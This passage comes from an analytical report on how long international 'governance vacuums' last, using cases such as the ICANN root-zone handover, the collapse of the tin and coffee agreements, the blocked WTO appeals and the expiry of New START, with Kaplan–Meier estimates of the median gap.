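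The old contracts stayed in place while this went on. On 30 September 1998, the last day of the Network Solutions agreement, the government extended it by a week, and then by two years. The Internet Corporation for Assigned Names and Numbers (ICANN) was incorporated in California the same day. Postel, who had helped to design it, died on 16 October, but his staff carried on his work. ICANN's *Memorandum of Understanding with the Department of Commerce* (1998) is dated 25 November and records that ICANN's board authorised the signing on 21 November.

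The memorandum set up a joint project to prepare the transfer and left the Commerce Department in control of the root. Commerce formally recognised ICANN as the White Paper's new corporation on 26 February 1999, according to a list of documents kept by NTIA. Network Solutions held out longer, and its registry agreement with ICANN, which covered .com, .net and .org, did not take effect until 10 November 1999. NTIA's *Amendment 1* to the memorandum shows that ICANN still needed Commerce's approval to amend that agreement.

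Five events could pass for the start of a vacuum, and it could have ended either with the memorandum or with the registry agreement that brought the largest registry under ICANN's rules:

| Possible start | Date | Months to the memorandum | Months to the registry agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Network Solutions begins charging | 14 September 1995 | 38 | 50 |
| Supporters sign the Geneva plan | 1 May 1997 | 19 | 30 |
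| Postel redirects root servers | 28 January 1998 | 10 | 21 |
| White Paper takes effect | 10 June 1998 | 5½ | 17 |
| Network Solutions agreement reaches its original end date | 30 September 1998 | 2 | 13 |

The figures measure only how long people argued over who would take over, because none of the five dates marks a breakdown. The fee changed what a name cost, and the Geneva plan, a proposed replacement, never started. Postel's test moved the master copy without altering it. The White Paper announced that the government planned to withdraw but kept it in its role until then, and the Network Solutions agreement did not lapse.

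### Ending the American role, 2014–16

The White Paper had set 30 September 2000 as the latest date for the government to withdraw. Instead, Commerce and ICANN renewed their memorandum a year at a time and then, in 2003, for three years (Mark 2003, *Commerce Grants ICANN Another Three Years*). The US government kept a limited but real role in changes to the root zone. If the operator of .fr wanted to list a new server, it applied to ICANN, which checked the request and passed it to NTIA. NTIA authorised the change, and Verisign, which had bought Network Solutions, then edited the root zone and published it.

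Pressure to end this grew after Edward Snowden disclosed the extent of American surveillance in 2013. On 14 March 2014 NTIA announced that it intended to hand over its role, and asked ICANN to bring together the people affected to write a proposal. The plan had to have broad support and meet four conditions:

- support and enhance the "multistakeholder" model, in which companies, engineers, civil society and governments all take part
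- keep the DNS secure, stable and resilient
- meet the needs of those who used IANA's services
- keep the internet open

NTIA added that it would reject any plan that replaced it with a government or an intergovernmental organisation. It said its role would "remain unchanged" until there was a plan.

NTIA's contract with ICANN was due to expire on 30 September 2015, but by that summer the proposal was clearly going to be late. In August NTIA extended the contract by a year, with an option to add up to three more. The groups that dealt with names, numbers and technical standards had each written part of the plan, and a separate group worked on how to hold ICANN to account after US oversight ended. ICANN's board sent the whole package to the US government on 10 March 2016, two years after the announcement.

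Without the extension, the contract would have ended more than five months before a finished proposal existed and a full year before the handover. The servers would have kept running, but Verisign would have been waiting for authorisations from an agency whose own contract with ICANN had ended. With the extension, the operator of .fr could submit a change at any time in those thirty months and know who would approve it. Because the contract could be extended for further years, the old procedure would have continued if the groups had failed to agree or NTIA had rejected their proposal, so nobody had to accept a bad plan to avoid having no rules.

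NTIA found in June 2016 that the proposal met its conditions. Opponents in Congress, led by Senator Ted Cruz, argued that the change would expose the internet to control by authoritarian states, and four state attorneys general sued to stop it. A federal judge in Texas refused to block the change on 30 September. The contract expired that night, and from 1 October changes to the root zone no longer needed NTIA's approval. An affiliate of ICANN took over the IANA work under contract.

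Extending a contract removes the danger of a gap, but also much of the pressure to finish the handover. The United States withdrew sixteen years after the latest date it had set for itself, and for most of that time the parties renewed their existing arrangements. This suited ICANN and the US government well enough, but their critics much less.

### Who gave ICANN the right?

The law professor Michael Froomkin attacked the arrangement in *Wrong Turn in Cyberspace* (2000). He argued that ICANN was making public policy while claiming to coordinate technical matters. For example, it required people who registered names in .com to accept arbitration if a trademark owner challenged them. If ICANN was doing this for the Commerce Department, he argued, the department was making regulations without the public notice and comment that US law requires. If ICANN was acting independently, the department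 had handed public power to a private body, which the Constitution restricts.

Joe Sims, the lawyer who had helped set up ICANN, replied with Cynthia Bauerly in *A Response to Professor Froomkin* (2002). They argued that Commerce had never had regulatory power over domain names to give away, and that ICANN was a private body whose rules bound people by contract. No court settled the dispute. Commerce's veto over the Network Solutions agreement counts against their first claim, since a department with no power over domain names would hardly need a veto. Froomkin's constitutional objection lost most of its force in 2016, when the US government gave up the role on which the objection was based.

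Milton Mueller's objection remained after the handover. In *Ruling the Root* (2002) he argued that whoever controls the root can use it to regulate other things, because a name is worth so much that its owner will accept almost any condition to keep it. He thought that trademark owners and established technical bodies had built ICANN to suit themselves. The White Paper had called for an elected board. Internet users did elect five directors in 2000, including Karl Auerbach, who was known to use a rival root, but ICANN soon abolished those elections. Mueller wanted the United States to give up control of the root, but CircleID's *US Gov Announces Intent to Transition DNS Functions* (2014) reported his warning that ICANN, like any organisation, would try to strengthen itself and that "countervailing forces" would have to keep it in check.

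The 2016 reforms were partly a response to him. They let a body representing ICANN's communities remove directors and reject budgets, and strengthened an independent review of ICANN's decisions. Two articles from 2026 find this inadequate. CircleID's *ICANN Accountability Without gTLD Remedies Is Just Documentation* points to past applicants who won their cases against ICANN and still did not get the domain they had applied for. CircleID's *The Multi-Stakeholder Mirage* makes the more basic complaint that people who attend policy meetings have no public mandate to bind anyone else. ICANN could fix the first problem, but the second applies to any private rule-maker, including the agencies that assess oil prices. The usual defence is that network operators remain free to ignore ICANN, though that freedom is limited in practice by what an operator would lose by leaving.

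### The governments that wanted the UN in charge

Some governments have never accepted that a Californian corporation should run the root. At the UN's World Summit on the Information Society, which met in Geneva in 2003 and Tunis in 2005, several of them wanted an intergovernmental council to take over. They got a promise of "enhanced cooperation", which nobody defined, and an Internet Governance Forum that could discuss policy but not make it. The civil society coalition Best Bits sympathised with their complaint, writing in 2014 that one government's special role had troubled people for more than a decade, even if that government had not been very "hands-on".

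Both camps welcomed the American announcement that year, though for different reasons. UN officials saw it as a major step towards the multilateral governance they had long sought, according to Scoop's *UN Officials Applaud United States Intent to Transition Oversight* (2014). The ITU's secretary-general, Hamadoun Touré, praised a model "free from regulation by any one government". That wording leaves room for joint regulation by many governments, which NTIA had just ruled out. In Washington, a member of Congress insisted that "under no circumstances" should the contract go to any government, in a statement collected by ICANN (2014).

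Supporters of a larger UN role argue that the root matters to every country, yet ICANN, which runs it, answers to American courts and is influenced mostly by rich countries. ICANN's defenders reply that governments already control their own country domains and advise ICANN's board, and that a council of states would be slow and would give a vote to governments that censor the internet. They can also note that the critics failed to agree on a workable alternative in two decades. The critics can answer that they were never likely to get one while ICANN's defenders were content with the existing arrangement.

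The argument returned in the UN's twenty-year review of the summit. According to CircleID's *WSIS+20*, Russia and some governments from the Global South proposed a governmental track within the forum that could negotiate recommendations. Members of the G77, the main group of developing countries, spoke of a "governance deficit", according to Global Partners Digital (2025). In the final week, governments challenged 55 of the draft's 127 paragraphs, and the United States said it could not support the text. American technology organisations wrote to the State Department urging it to keep supporting the multistakeholder model, and the United States eventually stated its reservations without calling for a vote.

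The UN General Assembly's *Outcome document of the high-level meeting of the General Assembly* (2025), a resolution adopted on 17 December 2025, reaffirms that internet governance should be multistakeholder, repeats the phrase "enhanced cooperation", and makes the forum permanent. In place of a governmental track, it asks the forum to work on "a dialogue among Governments with the participation of all stakeholders". The resolution kept each side's preferred terms and did not change who controls the root.

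In April 2026, UN officials held an expert meeting on how to carry out the Internet Governance Forum's permanent mandate (Internet Governance Forum, 2026). ICANN gave the forum a one-time $1 million, according to CADE's *ICANN commits US$1 million*.

The dispute then moved to the ITU, whose members met in Doha from 9 to 27 November 2026. Two days before the opening, a group of African countries proposed changes to how the ITU reviews its treaty on international telecommunications, according to CircleID's *ITU Meeting in Doha to Consider Proposals Affecting Global Internet Governance*. Other proposals dealt directly with internet identifiers and DNS security. The Internet Society opposed expanding the ITU's remit into any work that existing bodies do. Of the 179 member states that attended, 158 signed the final texts, but the ITU has not published them or explained how it resolved these proposals,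 as CircleID's *ITU Sets Four-Year Priorities for Network Resilience, Connectivity and AI Standards* reported on 28 November. Whatever the texts contain, they could break the present order only if governments got network operators to point their resolvers at a different root.

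## Which broken orders took decades to replace, or were never replaced?

The breakdowns in money, oil pricing and radio are well documented partly because they ended. When a conference adopts a new article or frequency plan, it publishes its proceedings, delegates write memoirs, and students later learn about the gap as the prelude to what followed. There are far fewer records of vacuums that remain open.

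Counting only orders that have already been replaced can make governance vacuums look shorter than they are. Suppose ten orders break down in the same year, and five are replaced after two years and the other five after forty. Twenty years after the breakdown, the replaced orders would give an average vacuum of two years, when the true average is 21. Deliberately searching for long vacuums can make them look longer than they usually are. A list of orders that were never replaced can show how long a vacuum can last and why, but not how often this happens.

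| Rule that failed | Breakdown | State in early December 2026 | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed gold value of currencies | 21 September 1931 | Replaced by IMF par values in December 1946 | 15 years 3 months |
| Floor price for tin | 24 October 1985 | Never replaced | At least 41 years |
| Coffee export quotas | 4 July 1989 | Never replaced | At least 37 years |
| Binding appeals in WTO disputes | 11 December 2019 | Open, with an interim arrangement for 62 members | At least 6 years 11 months |
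| US–Russian limits on strategic nuclear arms | 5 February 2026 | Open, with no negotiations | At least 10 months |

### Gold after 1931

Under the gold standard, a central bank bought and sold gold at a fixed price in its own currency, which also fixed the exchange rates between currencies on gold. Britain stopped selling gold on 21 September 1931 after a run on the pound. By December the pound had fallen about 30 percent against the dollar. The Scandinavian countries soon left gold too, and Japan followed before the end of the year.

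The United States left the gold standard in April 1933. Two months later, delegates from more than sixty countries met in London to restore some order, and the main central banks and treasuries worked out a temporary truce on exchange rates. President Franklin Roosevelt rejected it on 3 July, arguing that a country's welfare depended more on the state of its own economy than on the price of its currency. The conference ended that month without a monetary settlement.

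Belgium, a member of the gold bloc, devalued in March 1935, but France and most of the other members did not devalue until September 1936. When France devalued, Paris, London and Washington issued matching statements, known as the Tripartite Agreement, in which Britain and the United States in effect promised not to respond with devaluations of their own. The statements set no exchange rates. From October, each treasury would give the others gold for the balances they acquired in its currency, at a price it could change with a day's notice. The franc fell again in 1937 and 1938. The interim agreement lasted until the Second World War brought exchange controls nearly everywhere.

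Governments adopted the text of the next lasting rules at Bretton Woods in July 1944, 154 months after Britain left gold. The IMF's founding articles became binding on 27 December 1945, after 171 months, and the Fund announced the first par values in December 1946, after 183. Practice followed the treaty in this case because the treaty created it. The count to December 1946 is 123 months if it starts in September 1936, when the gold bloc collapsed.

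The war can't explain the whole delay, since eight years had passed before it began. A better explanation is that the countries that left gold benefited, because they could cut interest rates and sell their exports more cheaply, while the gold bloc went on cutting wages and public spending. By 1936 no large government wanted the old duty back, and none had found a substitute that left it free to deal with unemployment at home. Bretton Woods offered such a substitute, because members could change their par values. In explaining the delay, the economic historian Charles Kindleberger put more weight on the lack of a country able and willing to lead.

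The 1930s also had some rules. Members of the Sterling Area kept their currencies steady against the pound, much as continental European countries kept theirs steady against one another after 1973. The governance vacuum was between the blocs.

### Tin and coffee

The International Tin Council, a London organisation of producing and consuming countries, kept the price of tin above a floor. Its manager bought metal for a buffer stock when the price fell towards the floor and sold when it approached a ceiling. The members could also limit exports. By the 1980s the floor was too high, because drinks companies had switched to aluminium cans and Brazil, which had never joined, was mining more and more tin. The manager kept buying, increasingly with borrowed money and on contracts for later delivery. On 24 October 1985 he told the London Metal Exchange that he could no longer pay, and the exchange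 stopped trading tin.

The International Tin Council owed banks and brokers about £900 million. Its member governments refused to cover the debt, and in 1989 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, ruled that the creditors could not make them. The governments settled for £182.5 million in 1990 and closed the council. A successor with a buffer stock would have had to borrow from the same banks, so it would have needed guarantees from governments that had just fought in court to avoid liability. Producers tried setting their own export quotas through the Association of Tin Producing Countries from 1987, but gave them up in the 1990s.

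The coffee agreements controlled exports and held no stock. From 1963 each producing country had a quota, and importing members turned away coffee that arrived without the right certificate. The quotas needed this enforcement because every exporter gained by selling more than its share. Importers stopped cooperating in 1989. American roasters wanted more of the mild coffees that Colombia and Central America grew, but Brazil would not accept a smaller share of the total. Exporters were also selling their surplus to countries outside the agreement at deep discounts, which annoyed the importers who paid the full price. The United States had supported the quotas partly to keep Latin America from turning communist, but by then it was less worried about that. Members suspended the quotas on 4 July 1989, and the price roughly halved within months.

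When the coffee quotas lapsed for the last time, people could reasonably have expected them to return, because members had already restored them twice. Members let the quotas lapse at the end of 1972, when producers wanted compensation for the devaluation of the dollar, and brought them back nearly eight years later, in October 1980. They suspended them again in February 1986, after a drought in Brazil raised prices, and restored them in October 1987. Later coffee agreements did not include quotas, and a scheme that producers ran without the importers failed around 2001, as Vietnam, which had not joined, was flooding the market.

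The figures of 41 years for tin and 37 for coffee are hard to compare with the 27 to 39 months for oil, because they measure the absence of a different kind of rule. The oil vacuum is counted as ending in 1988, when sellers had a shared way of finding a price. Tin and coffee sellers have one too, since most contracts refer to exchange quotations in London or New York. By that test, the gap in tin pricing had closed by June 1989 at the latest, when the London Metal Exchange resumed trading in the metal, and coffee hardly had a gap. Nobody has replaced the agreements between producers and consumers to hold back supplies of tin and coffee. Oil has never had such an agreement, since OPEC's quotas bind only producers.

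### Appeals at the World Trade Organization

A country that loses a case before a WTO panel, the tribunal that first hears a dispute, may appeal to the Appellate Body, which has seven seats. Three members must hear each appeal. The United States began blocking appointments in 2017, and when two members' terms ended on 10 December 2019, only one member remained, too few to hear a new appeal.

The WTO cannot adopt a panel's report while an appeal is pending, and an appeal stays pending if nobody can hear it. The losing country can therefore stop a ruling from becoming binding by appealing it "into the void".

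Brazil's dispute with the United States is a current example. On 24 November 2026 Brazil asked for a panel to rule on American duties of 25 percent and 12.5 percent on its goods, according to the WTO's *Brazil requests dispute panel regarding additional duties imposed by the United States* (2026). The United States objected, which under WTO rules can delay a panel but not prevent one. If Brazil then wins, the United States can leave the dispute unresolved by appealing.

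At the same meeting Colombia proposed, on behalf of 132 members, that the WTO begin filling the vacancies on its Appellate Body. It was the group's 102nd attempt, and the United States refused again. American officials argue that the body invented rights and obligations that members had never agreed to, and in October they listed 56 examples from 2000 to 2019. They also reject the idea that the body should keep working while members discuss reform. The 132 members answer that the treaty requires them to fill vacancies as they arise, even during reform talks.

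In 2020, some WTO members set up a partial substitute, the Multi-Party Interim Appeal Arbitration Arrangement, under which they agree in advance to send appeals between themselves to arbitration, as the WTO's existing rules allow. The arbitrators are chosen at random from a standing pool of ten. Cambodia joined in September 2026, bringing the arrangement to 62 members and 60.4 percent of world trade, according to European Commission figures reported in The Brussels Times' *EU welcomes Cambodia to WTO arbitration scheme* (2026). The arrangement applies only when both sides in a dispute belong to it. China and the European Union do, so they have a working appeal process for disputes with each other, but neither has one for disputes with the United States. The percentage therefore probably overstates how much trade the arrangement protects.

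This vacuum is likely to last because the United States, which would have to end it, loses little by waiting. It can still bring cases, and it can stop any ruling against it from becoming binding. The interim arrangement also makes waiting easier for its members, much as repeated contract extensions did for ICANN and its American overseers. Reform talks continue, with sessions in October and November on alternatives to litigation, access for poorer countries, and making panel reports final, which would remove the problem by abolishing appeals. But Trade β Blog's *WTO REFORM* (2026) judged in late October that the talks had produced many ideas but so far offered little prospect of agreement.

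### US and Russian nuclear arms

The New START treaty of 2010 limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. It expired on 5 February 2026. The inspections and data exchanges that let each side check the other had already stopped by then. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023, though both governments said they would keep to the limits. Counting the vacuum from the suspension would make it almost three years longer, but the expiry is the better starting date if the treaty's central rule was the numerical limits themselves.

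The United States and Russia had usually relied on promises during earlier gaps between treaties. When the first START treaty expired in December 2009, they said they would keep acting in its spirit, and New START took effect 14 months later. An older treaty on warheads remained in force during that gap. In 2025 President Vladimir Putin similarly proposed that both sides keep New START's central limits while they worked on a successor. President Donald Trump turned this down, according to the Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026), and his secretary of state called for a "new era" of arms control that would include China.

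A weaker understanding may have held for a time. Two days after New START expired, Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two governments discussed the outlines of a treaty. If the deal existed, it led to no treaty talks. When the six months were up, Kommersant's *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026) described two countries living without arms control, with Washington unwilling to hold a dialogue in the circumstances. In late September, the Kremlin's spokesman said that talks should have begun "yesterday" and would take a long time (DeCamp 2026, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*).

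On 19 November Trump, Putin and President Xi Jinping of China met for 80 minutes in Shenzhen and declared that their countries "will conduct a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks". The Arms Control Association points out that the three countries already hold such a dialogue with Britain and France, in a formal process that began in 2010 and has produced no tangible results on arms control. The declaration sets no limits on nuclear weapons and starts no negotiations on limits, so the governance vacuum remained in early December.

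The demand to include China is probably the largest obstacle. China has far fewer warheads than the United States or Russia and has long refused to negotiate limits until they come down towards its level. American officials are reluctant to accept limits that ignore China's growing arsenal. The Arms Control Association suggests taking two steps in parallel so that neither depends on the other. All five powers would freeze the size of their forces and pledge to add no warheads to existing missiles and bombers, while Washington and Moscow negotiated a successor to New START. The organisation campaigns for disarmament and, in its editorial, blames Trump more than the other leaders, but its account of the lack of negotiations agrees with Russia's.

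### What the large studies find

Five cases chosen for their length cannot show how often long vacuums occur. Political scientists have instead counted whole populations of international organisations, but selection bias also affects their results.

Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's study of deaths since 1815 covers 561 organisations founded up to 2005. By 2015, 218 of them (39 percent) had ceased to exist, at an average age of 23. Debre and Dijkstra (2020), in *Institutional design for a post-liberal order*, estimate a median lifespan of about 65 years. Much of the gap arises because the average covers only organisations that had died, while the median also includes survivors as censored cases. Differences between the samples, and between an average and a median, may also contribute.

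Debre and Dijkstra sampled 150 organisations from a list of 534, balancing the sample by region and field and including the most prominent ones. By 2014, 89 still existed, 36 had ended without a successor, 16 had been replaced by a new organisation and 9 had merged into an existing one. So 41 percent had ended in some way, close to Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's share, but only 24 percent had ended with nothing to take over their work.

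They then tested which features went with survival, using a proportional hazards model. In simple form it is

h(t) = h<sub>0</sub>(t) × e<sup>βx</sup>

where h(t) is the risk that an organisation of age t ends that year, h<sub>0</sub>(t) is the risk for a baseline organisation of the same age, x is a feature such as a large staff, and β measures how much the feature matters. For a secretariat of more than 50 people, β was −2.22 in the model for 1945 to 2014. Since e<sup>−2.22</sup> is about 0.11, an organisation with a large staff ran roughly a ninth of the risk of death of a similar one with a small staff. Over the whole period since 1815 the figure was just under a quarter.

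Wars between members, shifts in power, falling national income, escape clauses and most other kinds of treaty flexibility had no significant effect on whether an organisation died in these models. Members were more likely to replace an organisation when their preferences diverged, and less likely when it had strong institutions of its own.

The finding about staff is suggestive, but exact staff numbers were available for only 100 of the 150 organisations, and most of the other 50 had ended. The researchers coded an organisation as small if the literature gave no sign of a sizeable staff, so an obscure organisation that ended early would tend to be coded as small whatever its true size. Governments may also give more staff to the organisations they already mean to keep.

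Larger organisations do seem more likely to survive when size is measured more broadly. Dijkstra and Debre (2022), in *The Death of Major International Organizations*, counted an organisation as major if it had many members, strong institutions or a substantial staff. They checked the records of all 534 organisations and found that 10 percent of the major ones had died, against 33 percent of the minor ones. The 21 major deaths include the League of Nations, which governments dissolved because they thought it had failed.

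The field also matters. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that technical and scientific organisations were less likely to die than others, and that states often set up a successor when one did. Security organisations tended to die during geopolitical upheaval and not to be replaced. Organisations of commodity exporters were also fragile, since a fall in demand for one product could end them. The tin producers and the arms treaties fit this pattern only loosely, because the study counts organisations, not rules.

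Many organisations survive without doing much. In a study of 70 economic organisations between 1948 and 2013, Gray classed nearly 38 percent as zombies, meaning that they held meetings but their members traded less with each other than their wealth, distance and common language would predict. Gray classified the organisations year by year and pooled all the years to calculate the shares, so one organisation can appear in more than one category. The Arab Maghreb Union, for example, went from zombie in 1994 to alive in 2013. Zombies were more common where the secretariat had little autonomy or was in a city where diplomats earn hardship pay, which Gray used as a sign that good staff would be hard to attract.

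Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that an organisation that does very little can cheaply preserve its legal authority and a place to meet until governments want them again. The body that coordinated Marshall Plan aid in Europe lost its purpose in the 1950s but kept meeting, and in 1961 its members turned it into the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development.

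### Why an organisation's lifespan is a poor clock

These datasets measure how long organisations last, not how long a rule is missing after one ends. Debre and Dijkstra count the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade as a failure, for example, although its rules outlived it. In Eilstrup-Sangiovanni's data, 101 of the 218 organisations that ended were succeeded by or merged with another body, so nearly half passed on at least some of their work.

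A rule can also fail while its organisation carries on. The International Telecommunication Union, founded in 1865, survived both world wars, but Europe's broadcasters went ten and a half years without an effective frequency plan.

A count of organisations would miss much of what happened in the five long cases. No organisation ran the gold standard, and New START had only two parties, while the datasets require at least three. The WTO counts as surviving by any of these definitions, and so does the International Coffee Organization, which still meets and publishes statistics 37 years after its members gave up quotas. Only the Tin Council has closed, and it did so almost five years after it stopped defending the price of tin.

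## How do the lengths compare?

Twelve of the episodes qualify as governance vacuums, and six of them have a known or approximate settled-practice date. The median length of those six is 35 months. Including the other six, each counted for as long as it has lasted, raises the estimated median to 126 months. That estimate ranges from 39 to 183 months under reasonable changes to the dates or the list of cases.

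The table gives months since breakdown in brackets. A plus sign marks a censored case, with open vacuums counted up to 5 December 2026.

| Episode | Type | Breakdown | Settled practice | Agreement | Legal force |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US radio | National | 8 July 1926 | June 1927 to Nov 1928 (11–28) | 23 Feb 1927 (7½) | 23 Feb 1927 (7½) |
| Gold value of currencies | Ended | 21 Sept 1931 | Dec 1946 (183) | July 1944 (154) | 27 Dec 1945 (171) |
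| European radio | Ended | Sept 1939 | 15 March 1950 (126) | 15 Sept 1948 (108) | 15 March 1950 (126) |
| North American radio | Censored for practice, Cuba only | 29 March 1949 | Unknown (20+) | 15 Nov 1950 (20) | 19 April 1960 (133) |
| Exchange rates | Ended | 15 Aug 1971 | 16 March 1973 (19) | 8 Jan 1976 (53) | 1 April 1978 (79) |
| Duty to settle in gold | Censored | 15 Aug 1971 | Open (663+) | Open | Open |
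| OPEC's single price | Ended | April or Dec 1979 | Oct 1981 (22–31) | Oct 1981 (22–31) | None |
| Oil pricing method | Ended | 1 Oct 1985 | 1988 (27–39) | None | None |
| Floor price for tin | Censored | 24 Oct 1985 | Open (493+) | Open | Open |
| Coffee export quotas | Censored | 4 July 1989 | Open (449+) | Open | Open |
| WTO appeals | Censored | 11 Dec 2019 | Open (83+) | Open | Open |
| US–Russian nuclear limits | Censored | 5 Feb 2026 | Open (10+) | Open | Open |
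| Oil, companies to governments | Handover, 1973 | None | – | – | – |
| Internet names, to ICANN | Handover, 1998–99 | None | – | – | – |
| US–Russian limits, START to New START | Handover, 2009–11 | None | – | – | – |
| Internet names, end of US oversight | Handover, 2016 | None | – | – | – |

The calculations exclude the four handovers because they have no length. Cuba's plus sign means that the vacuum's end date is unknown, and it may or may not still be open today.

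### Counting vacuums that have not ended

In 1958 the statisticians Edward Kaplan and Paul Meier published a method for estimating durations when some cases are unfinished. Their estimator is

S(t) = ∏ (1 − d<sub>i</sub>/n<sub>i</sub>)

where S(t) is the estimated share of vacuums still open t months after breakdown. The product has one factor for each length, up to t, at which a vacuum ended. In each factor, d<sub>i</sub> is the number of vacuums that ended at that length, and n<sub>i</sub> is the number still open and under observation just before it. An unfinished case adds one to every n<sub>i</sub> until it reaches its present length. It then drops out without counting as an ending.

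For settled practice, the calculation below takes the longest figure wherever the table gives a range.

| Months | What happens | Cases under observation | Factor | S(t) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | Nuclear limits drop out, still open | 12 | – | 1.00 |
| 19 | Exchange rates end | 11 | 10/11 | 0.91 |
| 20 | Cuban radio drops out, end unknown | 10 | – | 0.91 |
| 28 | US radio ends | 9 | 8/9 | 0.81 |
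| 31 | OPEC's single price ends | 8 | 7/8 | 0.71 |
| 39 | Oil pricing method ends | 7 | 6/7 | 0.61 |
| 83 | WTO appeals drop out, still open | 6 | – | 0.61 |
| 126 | European radio ends | 5 | 4/5 | 0.48 |
| 183 | Gold value of currencies ends | 4 | 3/4 | 0.36 |
| 449 to 663 | Coffee, tin and the duty to settle drop out, still open | 3 | – | 0.36 |

The nuclear limits lapsed only ten months ago, and no vacuum in the list had ended by that age, so this case drops out without affecting the estimate. Eleven cases remain when the exchange-rate vacuum ends at 19 months, which reduces the share still open to 10/11. Cuba then drops out, leaving nine cases when the US radio vacuum ends at 28 months. The share still open falls to 10/11 × 8/9, or 0.81.

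The estimated median for settled practice is 126 months, or ten and a half years, which is the first length at which the share falls to one half or below. The median can't lie between 39 and 126 months because no vacuum on the list ended in that range.

The curve stops at 0.36. Tin and coffee are on the list because nobody replaced their rules, so this figure is not evidence that a third of all vacuums last forever.

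For legal force the calculation has ten cases. The two oil gaps drop out because oil pricing never had a treaty. US radio comes first at 7½ months, followed by exchange rates at 79, European radio at 126, North American radio at 133 and the gold value of currencies at 171:

9/10 × 7/8 × 5/6 × 4/5 × 3/4 = 0.39

The share is still 0.53 before the last factor is applied, so the median time to legal force is 171 months, or 14 years and three months. Adding the oil pricing method as a vacuum that still has no treaty does not change the median.

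### How far the medians move

Each row below makes one change to the original calculation and keeps everything else the same.

| Change | Median for settled practice | Median for legal force |
|---|---|---|
| None | 126 | 171 |
| Leave out US radio | 183 | 171 |
| Use the shortest figure in each range | 126 | 171 |
| Start the gold case when the gold bloc collapsed (September 1936) | 123 | 133 |
| Start European radio at Germany's surrender (May 1945) | 183 | 171 |
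| Start nuclear limits at Russia's suspension (February 2023) | 183 | 171 |
| Start exchange rates in March 1973, which leaves no gap | 183 | 171 |
| Treat exchange rates as still without a rule | 183 | Never reached |
| Add coffee's two earlier lapses (93 and 20 months) | 93 | 133 |
| Leave out tin, coffee and the duty to settle | 39 | 126 |

Dropping the US case, the only national one, lengthens the median time to settled practice by almost five years. That case is short, and without it the share of cases still open at 126 months rises from just under half (0.48) to just over half (0.54).

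Moving the start of the European radio gap to 1945 shortens that vacuum from 126 months to 58 but lengthens the median. The WTO case is still under observation at 58 months, so European radio is one of six open cases instead of one of five. Its ending therefore lowers the survival curve by a sixth, to 0.505. This is still just above 0.5, so the median moves to the next ending, at 183 months. The estimate rests on too few cases to be quoted to the nearest year.

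The last row matters most. If controls on the supply of tin and coffee and the duty to settle in gold are excluded as too unlike the other rules to compare, the median is a little over three years. The choice between three years and ten therefore depends mainly on which rules belong on the list, and no statistical method can settle that.

Twelve cases would leave a wide margin of error even if they had been drawn at random. The usual 95 percent interval for the median starts at 31 months and has no upper limit. Selection bias widens the margin further, and very short vacuums are probably missing, because one that closed within a week or two would have left few records.

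The cases are also not independent. The two monetary rules of 1971 lapsed on the same evening, and OPEC's price failed twice with mostly the same governments taking part. The method assumes that a vacuum that is still open is as likely to end as others were at the same age. That is doubtful for WTO appeals, where the country that could end the gap loses little by waiting.

The cases show that a field can acquire a lasting new practice within two years or go more than forty years without replacing a rule. But 126 months is not a forecast of how long the next vacuum will last, and a claim about how long vacuums "usually" last would require a list of cases compiled without knowing how each one ended.

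### Practice and law

Whether practice or law came first varies by case. Currencies floated for 60 months before floating became legal, and no treaty ever covered formula pricing for oil. Europe's radio plan took effect in practice and in law at the same time. Law preceded practice by a year for the gold value of currencies and by 4 to 21 months for American radio.

Legal dates can therefore make a gap look shorter or longer than it was in practice. US radio has the fastest legal recovery in the table, at 7½ months, but practice may have taken 28 months to settle, longer than for exchange rates. The legal gap for exchange rates was more than four times as long as the gap in the markets. The difference is largest for North American radio, which had a legal gap of 133 months even though Canada and the United States had no gap in practice.

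The time from agreement to legal force is easier to compare, because both dates are recorded. It was 17 months for the IMF's founding articles, 18 months for the European radio plan, 27 months for the IMF amendment on floating exchange rates, and 113 months for the North American radio agreement.

### How long treaties usually take

Those paper dates can be checked against larger samples of treaties. *Environmental ratification moves* (Mazzega) covers 51 treaties on the environment and the sea and reports the time from adoption to entry into force for 49 of them. The median was 53 months, the average 57 and the longest 207. *Post-Negotiation Impasses in the Environmental Domain* (Korula, 1992), an older study of 61 environmental treaties, found an average of about 50 months for European countries.

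Treaties in other fields can enter into force sooner. Knowledge Ecology International's *Number of Countries to Enter into Force* lists treaties on subjects from outer space to tobacco, and the median for those not mainly about intellectual property was about 22 months. Arms control treaties vary widely. The 1963 ban on most nuclear tests took two months to enter into force and the Chemical Weapons Convention took almost 56, according to the dates in Bennett (2025), in *Evolution of Treaties*. Three of the four international intervals in the table are shorter than Mazzega's median, and only the North American one looks slow.

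These averages leave out treaties that never took effect. The comprehensive ban on nuclear tests, adopted in September 1996, was still not in force when Bennett wrote. According to the Union of International Associations, 41 of the 179 multilateral treaties deposited with the UN Secretary-General had not entered into force by June 1968. Some of the 41 were recent and may have entered into force later. Even so, an average of the other 138 would have been too short because it left out treaties that were still waiting, just as an average of finished vacuums is too short because it leaves out those that have not ended.

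A treaty can also enter into force before every important country has joined. The Arms Trade Treaty entered into force in December 2014, but *Signed but Not Sealed* (Andersson Sundén, Sánchez García and colleagues, 2026) counts 33 countries that signed without ratifying, and adds that current UN records show 25.

The best figures on the negotiations that come before adoption are for trade. Moser and Rose, in *Why Do Trade Negotiations Take So Long?*, timed 88 regional trade agreements from the announcement of talks to the deal and found an average of 28 months. Worldwide trade rounds ranged from 4 months, with 13 participants, to 91 months, with 123. The Doha round had passed 123 months without finishing when they wrote in 2012. They studied regional deals because they thought there were too few world rounds to generalise from. In their model, doubling the number of partners cuts the chance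 of concluding in any given month by about 36 percent.

US trade deals have taken an average of 18 months from launch to signing and 45 months from launch to implementation, according to figures from Caroline Freund and Christine McDaniel in Apollo's *It takes on average 18 months to sign a trade deal* (2025). The advocacy group Knowledge Ecology International examined texts mostly on intellectual property and found that governments generally negotiated them in under four years, and often in under two. Its list and Moser and Rose's both include only talks that succeeded.

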